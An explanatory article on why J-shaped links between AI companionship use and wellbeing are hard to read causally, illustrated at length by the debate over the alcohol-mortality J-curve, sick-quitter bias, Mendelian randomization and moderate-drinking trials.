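# How to interpret J-shaped links between AI use and wellbeing

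## What a J-shaped link claims

In a J-shaped curve, a bad outcome such as loneliness, depression or death is lowest among people with moderate exposure to something, somewhat higher among people with none, and highest among people with heavy exposure. On a graph with exposure along the bottom, the line dips and then climbs well above where it began. For a good outcome, such as life satisfaction, the curve is upside down, rising a little and then falling a long way. The best-known example is alcohol. Many studies linked light drinking to lower mortality before other researchers challenged the finding. Psychologists have proposed the same shape for teenagers' screen time. Many people now expect it of AI companionship, which means using a chatbot for company, friendship, romance or emotional support, but the evidence for that is thinner than the idea's popularity suggests.

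If a survey finds that people who chat with an AI a little are less lonely than people who never do, it doesn't show that someone who has never done it would become less lonely by starting. Commentators have drawn that inference about screens. Przybylski and Weinstein (2017), in *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, surveyed 120,115 English adolescents and found that mental wellbeing tended to peak at moderate levels of screen use. Scientific American reported this to parents with the advice to "consider the benefits before you pull the plug entirely". But the survey compared different teenagers with one another and didn't test what happens when teenagers stop using screens.

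### Two arms, two claims

The left arm of a J compares no use with moderate use, and the right arm compares moderate use with heavy use. "Moderate use is best" therefore combines two claims, and each needs its own evidence. Greenland (2005) explains in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* that an effect is always a relation between the outcomes of two different actions in the same subject. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs. Similarly, twenty minutes a day with a chatbot might leave a person less lonely than three hours would, but just as lonely as no use would.

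The two arms of the J can also have different causes. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of companionship and wellbeing, cites some earlier studies as evidence of relief, because a companion is always available and leaves users feeling heard, and others as evidence of harm, because heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact. Combining these findings produces a J, even if none of those studies observed one.

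Przybylski and Weinstein's "digital Goldilocks hypothesis" holds that too little technology may cut a teenager off from friends' news and shared pursuits, while too much may crowd out other activities. Under the rival displacement hypothesis, technology only crowds out other activities, so harm grows from the first hour. In Przybylski and Weinstein's data, the decline at high use was more consistent than the rise at low use. Beyond the turning point, wellbeing fell with every kind of screen use. Below it, wellbeing rose with some kinds, stayed flat with others, and was already falling with weekend smartphone use. A later analysis, *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing*, found little support for the Goldilocks pattern.

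People can recommend moderation without claiming that a link is J-shaped. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia who studies chatbots and loneliness, compares chatbots to junk food. Somebody who is starving and has only chips should eat the chips. The comparison is about how hungry the person is, much more than how many chips they eat. Dunn suggests that a chatbot may be worth turning to for people badly short of company. If so, a curve averaged over everybody could show a shallow left arm that describes almost nobody, because a few people get real help and the rest get none.

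### The same people under two doses

Statisticians make the non-user's question precise with potential outcomes. Let Y be a person's loneliness score six months from now. Y(none) is the score that person would have after six months without AI companionship, and Y(moderate) is the score the same person would have after six months of moderate use. Both quantities make sense for everyone, but only one of them ever comes true. Write E for an average over a population. The causal effect on the left arm is then

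E[Y(moderate)] − E[Y(none)],

which compares the same people under two doses. A survey gives something else:

E[Y | moderate] − E[Y | none].

The vertical bar means "among those who actually did this", so the comparison is between two different groups of people.

The two quantities can be very different. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins imagine twenty members of Zeus's family, thirteen of whom receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all twenty had the operation, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet seven of the thirteen who received a transplant died (54%), compared with three of the seven who did not (43%). A reader who saw only those rates might wrongly conclude that transplants increase the risk of death. The gap could arise if the sicker relatives were the ones who received transplants.

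A little algebra shows where such a gap comes from. Adding and subtracting the loneliness that moderate users would have had without AI splits the survey difference into two parts:

E[Y | moderate] − E[Y | none] = {E[Y(moderate) | moderate] − E[Y(none) | moderate]} + {E[Y(none) | moderate] − E[Y(none) | none]}

The first pair of braces contains the effect of moderate use on the people who chose it. The second contains the baseline gap, which is how much the two groups would differ in loneliness if nobody used AI. If moderate users score 17 on a loneliness scale and non-users score 19, the difference of −2 could be a 2-point benefit with no baseline gap. The same survey result could also come from a half-point harm combined with a baseline gap of −2.5, if sociable people were the ones who tried the chatbot.

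Even a perfect estimate of the effect on current users would not show whether a non-user should start, because the effect on non-users may be different. In the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, the economist Scott Cunningham describes a hypothetical doctor who knows exactly which of ten patients a ventilator would help and treats only those. On average, the five treated patients gain 4.4 years of life, while the other five would have lost 3.2 years on the ventilator. Yet the raw comparison shows the treated patients living 0.4 years less than the untreated. People don't have that doctor's foresight when they decide whether to use a chatbot, but they do have some idea of what suits them, so those who have stayed away may have the least to gain.

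Randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not removes the baseline gap, because the two groups would on average have been equally lonely without it. In an ideal trial, the difference in loneliness between them is therefore the causal effect. Without random assignment, researchers have to argue that there is no baseline gap or that they have adjusted for it.

### What can come between a survey and an effect

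Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both AI use and wellbeing, linking them without either causing the other. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that those with a graduate degree had about three times the odds of using AI daily as those who had not finished high school. People with higher incomes were also more likely to use AI daily. Educated and well-paid people tend to be less depressed regardless of whether they use AI, so a comparison that ignored schooling and income would make AI use look better for wellbeing than it is.

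Reverse causation means that wellbeing changes use, rather than the reverse. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that people who felt less socially connected later used social chatbots more. This pattern would raise the right arm of a J even if the extra use had no effect on wellbeing. Reverse causation may not be the full explanation, because the study also found that increased use predicted increased loneliness on a single-item measure of emotional isolation.

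Selection bias is distortion caused by who enters, stays in or is left out of the groups compared. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, recruited people who had used Character.AI, a platform for talking with invented characters, for more than a month. Anyone who tried it, felt worse and left within two weeks could not appear in the sample. About a year later, 439 of the 1,182 participants came back, and those who had started with higher wellbeing or more intensive use were less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but no correction can account for what they did not measure. Economists, including Cunningham, often use "selection bias" more broadly to mean the entire baseline gap. The narrower meaning is more useful here because selection bias and confounding have different remedies. Measuring more background characteristics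 can reduce confounding, but it does not add the people who never entered the study.

An estimand is the exact causal quantity a study aims to measure, including who is studied, which doses are compared, what outcome is measured and over what time. *Estimands in Real-World Evidence Studies* (2023) calls it "the target of estimation". An international guideline asks drug-trial researchers to specify five things, which *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) lists as the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure and the "intercurrent events", which are events after the start of treatment that complicate the comparison, such as a patient stopping the drug. For AI use, an estimand might be the average difference in loneliness after six months if adults who have never used AI for company talked with a general assistant for fifteen minutes a day, compared with continuing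 not to, counting those who give up along the way. "The effect of moderate AI use" is not an estimand because it doesn't specify the people, doses, outcome or time period.

### What the dose is, and what "moderate" means

"AI use" can refer to minutes, frequency, purpose or type of product, and a person can be high on one and low on another. Perlis and colleagues asked how often people used AI, from never to multiple times a day, and separately whether they used it for work, school or personal purposes. Zhang and colleagues measured how much chatbots were part of people's daily lives, how much people used them as companions, and how much they confided in them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey, found that the link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was stronger among people whose use was more intense, so describing the exposure required both purpose and intensity.

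The type of product also matters, because a study restricted to companion apps would miss much of people's use of AI for company or support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults had sought company, social contact or emotional support from an AI within the previous year. Most of them (68%) had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used products built for companionship.

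"Moderate" has no agreed meaning. Przybylski and Weinstein defined it as use below the point where the fitted curve turned down, which ranged from 1 hour 40 minutes for video games on a weekday to 4 hours 50 minutes for watching videos at the weekend. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, sorted 404 users into clusters and called two of them "moderate" because their use was near the sample's average. The "well-adjusted moderate users" had low loneliness and the "lonely moderate users" had high loneliness. All 404 used a companion chatbot at least weekly, so the average is for regular users only, and the sample had no non-users to form the left arm of a J.

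Kirk and colleagues used the word in yet another sense. They randomly assigned people to versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Everyone in the main trial was to talk to their version for five to ten minutes each weekday. The "moderately relationship-seeking" versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. This curve peaks in the middle, but the dose is the model's manner, and the outcome is how much people liked the model and grew attached to it. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

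Loosely defined doses are also a problem for potential outcomes. *Causal Inference* points out that Y(moderate) has a definite value only if there is one version of "moderate", or if all versions have the same effect. A transplant by a skilled surgeon is a different treatment from one by a clumsy surgeon, and fifteen minutes of role-play may be a different treatment from fifteen minutes of talk about a divorce. The notation also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on other people's choices. That assumption is doubtful for companionship because, as Zhang and colleagues note, when a user turns from friends to a chatbot, the friends lose company too.

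### How large is 0.1 SD?

Studies measure loneliness and depression on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Liu and colleagues used the eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate how often they have feelings such as lacking companionship. The standard eight-item form is scored from 8 to 32. If scores in a sample had an SD of 5 points, 0.1 SD would be half a point. Zhang and colleagues had only one direct loneliness item, "I feel lonely", with an SD of 1.87 at the start, so 0.1 SD is about a fifth of a point.

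The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire that asks how often nine symptoms have occurred in the past two weeks. Each symptom scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression and is a usual threshold for referral to treatment. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the SD was 6.7, so 0.1 SD is about 0.67 points, less than the one-point change from "not at all" to the next answer on a single symptom. If scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

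Few individuals would notice a change of that size, though it can add up across a population. Daily AI users in the same survey averaged 7.4 points and everyone else averaged 6.3, a raw gap of roughly 0.16 SD, and 32.0% of the daily users scored 10 or more, against 25.9% of the others. Przybylski and Weinstein compared their own result with those for ordinary habits. The link between wellbeing and screen use beyond the turning points averaged −0.18 SD, while the links with regular breakfast and regular sleep were 0.54 and 0.58 SD. Those are also associations, and if something as loosely related to mood as breakfast comes with a gap of half an SD, a modest baseline difference between users and non-users could easily produce a left arm of 0.1 SD.

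### Three readings of the same curve

A survey that shows a J for loneliness is compatible with at least three accounts of what AI companionship does.

| Reading | Moderate use instead of none | Heavy use instead of moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, then harm | Lowers loneliness | Raises loneliness |
| Harm at high doses only | No effect; non-users were lonelier anyway | Raises loneliness |
| No effect | No effect; non-users were lonelier anyway | No effect; lonelier people use it more |

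Each row of the table fits the same graph but leads to different advice. If moderate use helps and heavy use harms, a lonely non-user has some reason to start and a heavy user has reason to cut down. If only heavy use harms, the heavy user should still cut down, but the non-user gains nothing by starting. If AI has no effect, neither will become less lonely by changing their use. Mixed cases are also possible. For example, moderate use could reduce loneliness while the right arm of the J comes entirely from lonely people using AI more. The non-user only needs to know whether moderate use helps (the middle column), and even good evidence that heavy use is harmful doesn't answer that.

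## How the alcohol J-curve was challenged

Researchers agree that heavy drinking shortens lives, but they have argued about the left arm of the alcohol curve since the 1980s. They disagree about whether light drinkers outlive non-drinkers because of the alcohol or because the non-drinkers were already more likely to die. Most tests since then have weakened the case for a benefit but have not ruled one out.

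### The classic curve

Di Castelnuovo and colleagues' meta-analysis *Alcohol dosing and total mortality in men and women* (2006) pooled the results of 34 prospective studies, which recorded people's drinking first and then followed them to see who died. The studies covered 1,015,835 people, of whom 94,533 died. Mortality was lower among drinkers than non-drinkers up to about four drinks a day in men and two in women. At the dose with the lowest mortality, it was 17% lower in men and 18% lower in women than among non-drinkers. At high doses, it was higher than among non-drinkers.

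Many doctors took the J-curve as evidence that light drinking was beneficial. In *Drinking Levels and Death*, a summary for clinicians, Kraemer (2007) noted that risk was lowest at half a drink a day and concluded that the research as a whole supported a beneficial effect of low-level drinking. In the 2006 results, the maximum protection was 16% after adjusting for measured differences between drinkers and non-drinkers, compared with 19% without adjustment. The small change made confounding seem an unlikely explanation for the curve, but adjustment can't correct for having the wrong people in the comparison group.

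### People who stopped because they were ill

Sick-quitter bias comes from counting people who stopped because they were unwell as never exposed. Shaper, Wannamethee and Walker raised the problem in *Alcohol and Mortality in British Men* (1988). Many surveys ask only about current drinking, so they group a man who gave up last year after a heart attack with men who have never drunk, and his death raises the measured death rate among abstainers.

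In 2006 Kaye Fillmore and colleagues sorted 54 mortality studies by whether they had made this kind of error. Only seven had avoided it, and they showed no lower mortality among moderate drinkers. Researchers still make the mistake. *Alcohol consumption and mortality among stroke survivors* (2026) used former drinkers as its comparison group and reported death rates 29% lower in mild drinkers and 34% lower in moderate drinkers. The rate was also 29% lower in heavy drinkers, although that estimate was compatible with chance. People who give up alcohol after a stroke may do so because the stroke was severe, which would raise the death rate in the comparison group.

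*Do "Moderate" Drinkers Have Reduced Mortality Risk?* (Stockwell et al., 2016) tested the objection on 87 studies with 3,998,626 participants and 367,103 deaths. It reported relative risks, meaning each group's risk of dying divided by that of abstainers, so a value of 0.86 means a 14% lower risk. Without correction, the studies showed the classic J-curve. Low-volume drinkers, who averaged 1.3 to 24.9 grams of alcohol a day (a US standard drink contains 14 grams), had a relative risk of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.90). Former drinkers had a relative risk of 1.22 (1.14 to 1.31), as the sick-quitter objection predicts.

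The researchers then corrected for studies that counted former or occasional drinkers as abstainers, and for other features of study quality. The figure for low-volume drinkers moved to 0.97 (0.88 to 1.07). That interval runs from a 12% reduction in risk to a 7% increase, so the correction removed the evidence for a benefit but didn't show that there is none.

Former drinkers probably don't explain the whole shift. Suppose that lifetime abstainers and light drinkers die at the same rate, that former drinkers die at 1.22 times that rate, and that former drinkers make up half of the non-drinking group. Non-drinkers then have an average risk 1.11 times that of light drinkers, so light drinkers appear to have a relative risk of 1 ÷ 1.11, or 0.90. This apparent benefit is large but still smaller than the one in the uncorrected data, and it would be even smaller if former drinkers made up less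 of the group. If light drinking has no real benefit, lifetime abstainers must also differ from drinkers in ways that affect how long they live.

### The same protection from under one drink a week

In Stockwell and colleagues' analysis, occasional drinkers, who averaged less than 1.3 grams of alcohol a day (less than one drink every ten days), had a relative risk of 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89). That was at least as low as the risk for low-volume drinkers, some of whom drank nineteen times as much. Of the paper's results, this is the hardest to reconcile with a causal reading.

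It is hard to see how so little alcohol could prevent one death in six, even if its effect levels off at a low dose. A more likely explanation is that both occasional and regular light drinkers have advantages that many non-drinkers lack, such as good health, money or an active social life. The whole drop in risk on the left of the curve then occurs between no alcohol and almost none, where alcohol itself is least likely to have an effect. The same warning would apply to chatbots if people who had tried one once or twice and regular moderate users were less lonely than non-users by the same amount.

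Zhao and colleagues (2023) updated the analysis in *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality*, using 107 studies with more than 4.8 million participants. They found no significant reduction in mortality at low or moderate intakes. Risk was significantly higher from 25 grams a day in women and from 45 grams in men. Much the same research group did both analyses and used many of the same studies, so the update is more an expansion of the 2016 analysis than an independent check on it.

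### One group of people, four analyses

Removing former drinkers from the comparison group fixes only half of the sick-quitter problem. Drinkers who become ill and stop are also missing from the drinking group, so any harm that alcohol did to them isn't counted there, and the remaining drinkers are those who were well enough to continue.

Srivatsa, Farkouh and colleagues (2026) tried to correct both halves in *Reassessing alcohol consumption and cardiovascular disease by addressing bias in observational data*. They used the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which from 2000 to 2002 enrolled Americans aged 45 to 84 with no known cardiovascular disease. Half of the 6,755 people in the analysis were followed for almost 18 years or more. The researchers ran the same data through four models, changing the comparison group and, in the last model, classifying former drinkers by how much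 they used to drink. The table gives the hazard ratios for a heart attack, which are like relative risks but also account for when each event happened.

| Comparison group | Occasional (up to 1 drink a week) | Light (2–7) | Moderate (8–14) | Heavy (over 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone not currently drinking | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Lifetime abstainers | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Occasional drinkers | 1 | 1.43 | 0.78 | 1.30 |
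| Occasional drinkers, with former drinkers moved back | 1 | 1.46 | 0.64 | 1.42 |

In the top two rows, occasional drinkers again look protected, with about 30% fewer heart attacks than people who drink nothing. Moderate drinkers do even better, and their apparent advantage grows slightly when former drinkers are removed from the comparison group, so sick quitters can't have produced it here. When occasional drinkers are the comparison group instead, the advantage of moderate drinking is no longer statistically significant and light drinking looks harmful.

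Most of this apparent harm follows from the choice of baseline, though Srivatsa and colleagues present it as harm that the usual analysis had hidden. Dividing the second row by the occasional drinkers' 0.68 gives almost exactly the third row. Light drinkers had about as many heart attacks as lifetime abstainers and many more than occasional drinkers. Whether these results suggest that light drinking is harmful depends on which group better shows what would happen to light drinkers if they didn't drink.

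Lifetime abstainers are a questionable comparison group. Only 23% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 40% of occasional drinkers and 47% of moderate drinkers, and 14% had diabetes, compared with 9% and 6%. Many people who say they have never drunk are also mistaken or untruthful. Srivatsa and colleagues cite studies in which 33% to 67% of self-described lifetime abstainers were former drinkers. Occasional drinkers resemble regular drinkers more closely, but they may be unusually healthy, in which case using them as the comparison group would make light drinking look worse than it is.

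In the final model, the curve for heart attacks goes up for light drinkers, down for moderate drinkers and up again for heavy drinkers. This pattern could easily be due to chance, since the sample had only 374 heart attacks and a few hundred moderate drinkers. Scans for calcium in the coronary arteries, a sign of accumulated damage, showed a steadier rise with drinking. Compared with occasional drinkers, the odds of severe calcification in the final model were 31% higher in light drinkers, 58% higher in moderate drinkers and 120% higher in heavy drinkers. Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the J-curve but don't disprove a benefit to the heart.

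### Protection where none should exist

A negative control is an exposure or outcome where a causal effect isn't plausible, so finding an association reveals bias. Occasional drinking is close to a negative control exposure because the dose is so small. Researchers can also use negative control outcomes, checking whether light drinkers seem protected from things that alcohol doesn't prevent.

Kassaw, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide such a check in *Alcohol consumption and the risk of all-cause and cause-specific mortality*. They studied 278,093 white British volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over a median follow-up of 12.6 years, 20,834 of them died. An ordinary analysis, adjusted for factors including smoking, education, body mass, exercise and self-rated health, gave a J-shaped link between drinking and death from all causes. It also gave J-shaped links for deaths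 from cancer, digestive disease and respiratory disease.

Alcohol causes several cancers and damages the liver and digestive tract. A protective effect on the heart might explain a J-curve for heart disease, but it can't explain why light drinkers die less often of digestive disease than non-drinkers. A general difference in health between the two groups explains both. Cancer and digestive disease aren't perfect negative controls, because alcohol does affect them, but its effect is harmful. Deaths from COVID-19 showed no association with drinking, which fits less well with the idea that non-drinkers are frailer in general.

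### Using genes in place of a trial

An instrumental variable is something that shifts exposure, is unrelated to confounders and affects the outcome only through exposure. For example, a lottery for free gym membership could be an instrument for exercise. Winners exercise more than losers, and because the draw was random, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. If the winners end up healthier, exercise is the likely reason.

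Mendelian randomization uses inherited genetic variants as the lottery. Children receive a random half of each parent's genes at conception, before they have had a chance to fall ill, earn money or choose friends. For drinking, the method works as follows:

1. Find genetic variants that go with heavier or lighter drinking. The best known are in *ADH1B*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol.
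2. Combine each person's variants into a score that predicts how much that person drinks.
3. Measure how much more people with high scores drink than people with low scores, and how much more often they die.
4. Divide the difference in deaths by the difference in drinking.

In symbols,

effect of alcohol on death = (effect of score on death) ÷ (effect of score on drinking).

Suppose people with high scores drink 2 grams a day more than people with low scores and have 6% higher odds of dying. If alcohol is the only reason for the gap in deaths, then 2 extra grams a day multiply the odds by 1.06. Eight extra grams, which make one British unit, multiply them by 1.06 four times over, or about 1.26. (The division in the formula takes place on a logarithmic scale, which is why the effects multiply.)

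Kassaw and colleagues applied the method to the same UK Biobank volunteers, using 94 variants, and the J-curve disappeared. Each additional 8 grams of alcohol a day multiplied the odds of death from any cause by 1.27 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.39), from cardiovascular disease by 1.30 (1.10 to 1.53), from cancer by 1.20 (1.08 to 1.33) and from digestive disease by 2.06 (1.36 to 3.12). The estimate for respiratory disease, 1.32, was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

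These effects are surprisingly large. If every 8 grams multiplied the odds of death by 1.27, a person drinking 40 grams a day would have more than three times the odds of a non-drinker. Ordinary comparisons in the UK Biobank show much smaller differences. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Health Impacts of Alcohol Depend on What You Drink* (2026), men who drank more than 40 grams a day and women who drank more than 20 were 24% more likely to die than people who drank little or nothing. Some gap is to be expected, because genetic scores reflect a lifetime of drinking rather than answers to a single questionnaire. The rest of the gap may be due to the genes affecting health in other ways.

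*A burden of proof study on alcohol consumption and ischemic heart disease* (Carr, Bryazka and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for Mendelian randomization: the genetic variants must predict drinking, nothing may influence both the variants and the outcome, and the variants must affect the outcome only through drinking. The last condition is the hardest to meet because one gene often affects several traits. In Kassaw and colleagues' data, people with higher alcohol scores differed in smoking and neighbourhood deprivation, although adjusting for both made little difference to the results. *Unravelling the complex causal effects of substance use behaviours on common diseases* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven versions of the method on simulated data. When variants strongly affected the outcome through other routes, no version could both avoid false positives and reliably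 detect real effects.

### How genetic studies can create false curves

An ordinary Mendelian randomization study estimates one slope for all levels of drinking. If a little alcohol helped and a lot did harm, the two effects could average out to zero. In *A Mendelian randomization study of alcohol use and cardiometabolic disease risk*, Kember, Rentsch and colleagues (2024) found a U-shaped association with coronary heart disease and type 2 diabetes among US veterans, but no association when they used genes to predict drinking. This is evidence against the idea that alcohol protects the heart at every dose, but much weaker evidence against a J-shaped effect.

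To look for a J, researchers have to estimate the slope separately among light, moderate and heavy drinkers. If they simply group people by how much they drink, the genes are no longer effectively random within each group, because drinking is partly a result of the genes. Somebody who drinks heavily despite genes for light drinking probably has another reason to drink, such as stress or hard-drinking friends. Among heavy drinkers, then, the genes are linked to stress and friends, and stress may affect health by itself.

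One way around this is to subtract the genes' predicted contribution and group people by the drinking that remains. But this works only if the genes change everyone's drinking by the same amount. Suppose a variant adds 1 gram a day for people who would otherwise drink lightly and 10 grams for those who would otherwise drink heavily. Subtracting an average of 4 grams from every carrier places the light drinkers among them too low and the heavy drinkers too high. Each group then contains carriers and non-carriers with different underlying inclinations to drink. Differences in their health can make the slope change from one group to the next even if alcohol has no effect on health.

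Kassaw and colleagues found this unevenness for alcohol, where genes had stronger effects at higher intakes. They argue that it undermines an earlier genetic study that reported a curved relationship between alcohol and both mortality and heart disease. Xue and colleagues found a more extreme case with tea. Compared with drinking no tea, one variant made people more likely to drink it moderately but less likely to drink it heavily.

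Kassaw and colleagues used a newer technique, the doubly ranked method. They first sorted people into sets with similar genetic scores, then ranked the members of each set by how much they drank. The lightest drinkers from all the sets formed one group, the next lightest another, and so on up to 25 groups. This method doesn't require the genes to have a constant effect on drinking. The results showed no clear bend for any cause of death, but noise in the 25 estimates can easily hide a shallow one, and the researchers say they can't fully exclude it. The method can also give wrong results if genes and drinking influence who takes part, which is a concern here because only about 5% of the people invited to join the database agreed.

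### The case for a real benefit

The strongest recent support for the J comes from the National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025). Its committee accepted only studies that separated former drinkers from people who had never drunk. Across eight such studies, moderate drinkers had 16% lower mortality than never-drinkers (relative risk 0.84, interval 0.81 to 0.87), so the J doesn't depend entirely on sick quitters. The committee reported this association with "moderate certainty", which by its definition means that new studies could change the conclusion.

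The relative risk of 0.84 may still depend on the kind of people who never drink. It matches the uncorrected figure that Stockwell and colleagues found for people who drink less than once a week. Among moderate drinkers, the committee found similar mortality in those who drank more and those who drank less (0.96, interval 0.87 to 1.06). We would expect that pattern if never-drinkers differ from everybody else, but it would also appear near the flat bottom of a genuine J. The committee was concerned about confounding in the studies, and it found a 10% higher risk of breast cancer in moderate drinkers than in never-drinkers.

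For a non-drinker, the relevant question is what happens to people who start drinking. *Running from Death* recorded drinking twice, about ten years apart, in 24,853 healthy Norwegian adults, then followed deaths for a median of 16.6 years. Abstainers who had begun to drink within recommended limits had a mortality hazard ratio of 1.20, whereas a benefit would have given a ratio below 1. People who take up drinking in middle age may do so for reasons that also affect their health, so the groups in this comparison, too, may already have differed.

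The evidence for a benefit from moderate drinking is stronger for heart disease than for overall mortality. Carr and colleagues combined 95 cohort studies, which follow people over time, with 27 case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. The risk of ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, was lowest at 23 grams of alcohol a day, 31% below the risk for non-drinkers (relative risk 0.69, interval 0.48 to 1.01). They then applied their "burden of proof" method, which uses the smallest effect consistent with the disagreement among studies. By that estimate, drinkers' risk was on average 4% lower, which they call a weak association. Their non-drinkers also included former drinkers.

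Carr and colleagues pooled genetic studies and found no effect of alcohol on heart disease, but their estimate was too imprecise to conflict much with the ordinary studies. At 10 grams of alcohol a day, the relative risk was 1.00, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.61, which includes the ordinary studies' estimate of 0.76.

Short randomized trials offer a possible mechanism. In the longest, CASCADE, researchers assigned 224 abstainers with type 2 diabetes to drink mineral water, white wine or red wine with dinner for two years. *A non-inferiority randomized trial testing an advice of moderate drinking pattern* (Martínez-González, 2024) reports that the red-wine group ended with more HDL ("good") cholesterol and fewer signs of metabolic syndrome than the water group. Because the drinks were assigned at random, social class and prior illness can't explain the difference. But Kassaw and colleagues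 point out that trials and genetic studies have found no sign that raising HDL prevents cardiovascular disease.

Martínez-González describes only one trial with a clinical result. Australian researchers randomized 140 drinkers with a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and those assigned to abstain had fewer recurrences over six months. However, the participants had been averaging about 17 drinks a week, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of one glass with dinner.

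### Wine, beer and social class

If alcohol protects the heart, the same amount should help whether it comes from wine or beer. In March 2026, researchers presented a test of this at an American College of Cardiology meeting. They followed 340,924 UK Biobank participants for an average of more than 13 years and compared drinkers with people who drank less than 20 grams of alcohol a week or none. Moderate wine drinkers were 21% less likely to die of cardiovascular disease, while people who drank even small amounts of spirits, beer or cider were 9% more likely to die of it.

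Alcohol alone can't explain that split, because all of these drinks contain it. The researchers suggest that polyphenols and antioxidants in red wine may help. They also say that people tend to drink wine with meals, and that wine drinkers eat better and have healthier habits, while beer, cider and spirits are associated with poorer diets. In Britain, better-off people are also more likely to drink wine. The researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status and lifestyle, but a few questionnaire answers can't capture every difference between households that have wine with dinner and those that don't.

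Both class and polyphenols could explain the result, but only polyphenols would make it a health benefit of wine. One way to distinguish them would be to study a place where prosperous people drank beer with their meals. Beer drinkers there should look healthy if the cause is class, but not if it is polyphenols. Neither explanation gives much support to the older claim that moderate drinking of any kind of alcohol is good for the heart.

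### The missing long-term trial

No one has completed a long randomized trial of how moderate drinking affects rates of death, heart attack and cancer. The closest attempt was MACH15, a trial run with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It was meant to compare one drink a day with abstention among 7,800 people at 16 sites. Enrolment began in January 2018, and the NIH ended the trial that June. Healio (2018) reports that 105 people had joined by then.

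The NIH stopped the trial because of how the researchers had obtained the funding and the grant. Five alcohol companies had pledged $67 million of the $100 million cost. Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency* (2018) reports that scientists and agency staff had solicited this money in breach of NIH rules, and that staff had steered the grant process toward a favoured team. According to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report*, the scientists had told alcohol executives in 2014 that the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe".

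Two NIH staff members had judged the trial too small to support significant conclusions, and the advisory committee doubted that it would adequately capture harms such as cancer. Cancers can take decades to develop, so a trial of a few years could show a benefit to the heart but miss much of the harm.

A Spanish trial, UNATI, is under way with European public funding. Martínez-González and colleagues plan to enrol at least 10,000 drinkers, men aged 50 to 70 and women aged 55 to 75, who have between 3 and 40 drinks a week. Half are repeatedly advised to abstain, and the rest are advised to keep to at most 14 drinks a week for men or 7 for women, preferably red wine, always with meals and never in binges. After four years the researchers will compare the groups on a combined measure that includes death, cardiovascular disease, cancer, cirrhosis, depression and dementia. UNATI is a non-inferiority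 trial, which tests whether moderation is worse than abstention by more than a margin set in advance. The main measurements are due to be completed in June 2028, according to the BiotechHunter page *Advice of Moderate Drinking Pattern Versus Advice on Abstention*.

Early figures suggest that the two groups may not differ enough in how much they drink to give a clear answer. *One-Year Change in Average Alcohol Intake in the First Participants* (Vázquez-Ruiz and Barbería-Latasa, 2026) covers the 1,170 people, out of 6,537 enrolled, who had a year of data. Men advised to abstain had gone from 23.4 to 11.6 grams of alcohol a day, which is still most of a standard drink, and men advised to drink moderately had gone from 22.6 to 18.5. Across both sexes, the advice to abstain cut average intake by 6.2 grams a day more than the advice to drink moderately, a difference of less than half a drink. Groups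 that drink similar amounts tend to have similar health, so a non-inferiority trial can find moderation no worse than abstention when hardly anyone has abstained.

UNATI will also leave part of the J-curve's left arm untested, because all its participants already drink. The trial can help drinkers decide whether to stop or cut down, but it can't show what would happen if an abstainer started drinking.

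### Where reviewers and guidelines stand in 2026

George, Naimi and colleagues published the *Alcohol Intake and Health Study* in 2026. According to The ASCO Post's *New Research Links Low Alcohol Consumption to Elevated Health Risks* (2026), the US government had commissioned the study to inform new dietary guidelines. Vox had earlier reported that the administration had not released it and that a health department spokesperson declined to address questions about it directly.

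George and colleagues estimated how drinking changes the risk of each disease or injury that they judged alcohol to cause or prevent, then weighted the results by how many Americans die of each one, rather than comparing total deaths in drinkers and non-drinkers. They found no net protection at any level of drinking. They estimated the lifetime risk of dying from alcohol at 1 in 1,000 or more for people who have over 7 drinks a week, 1 in 100 for people who have over 8.5, and about 1 in 25 for men who have 14, according to the passages reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Associated With Increased Risk Of Mortality And Morbidity*.

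The tenfold rise in risk between 7 and 8.5 drinks a week suggests that harms and benefits roughly cancel in the model at about one drink a day. The finding of no net protection therefore depends on how much benefit to the heart the model assumes. In the model's results, drinking less is still safer for anyone who has more than one drink a day.

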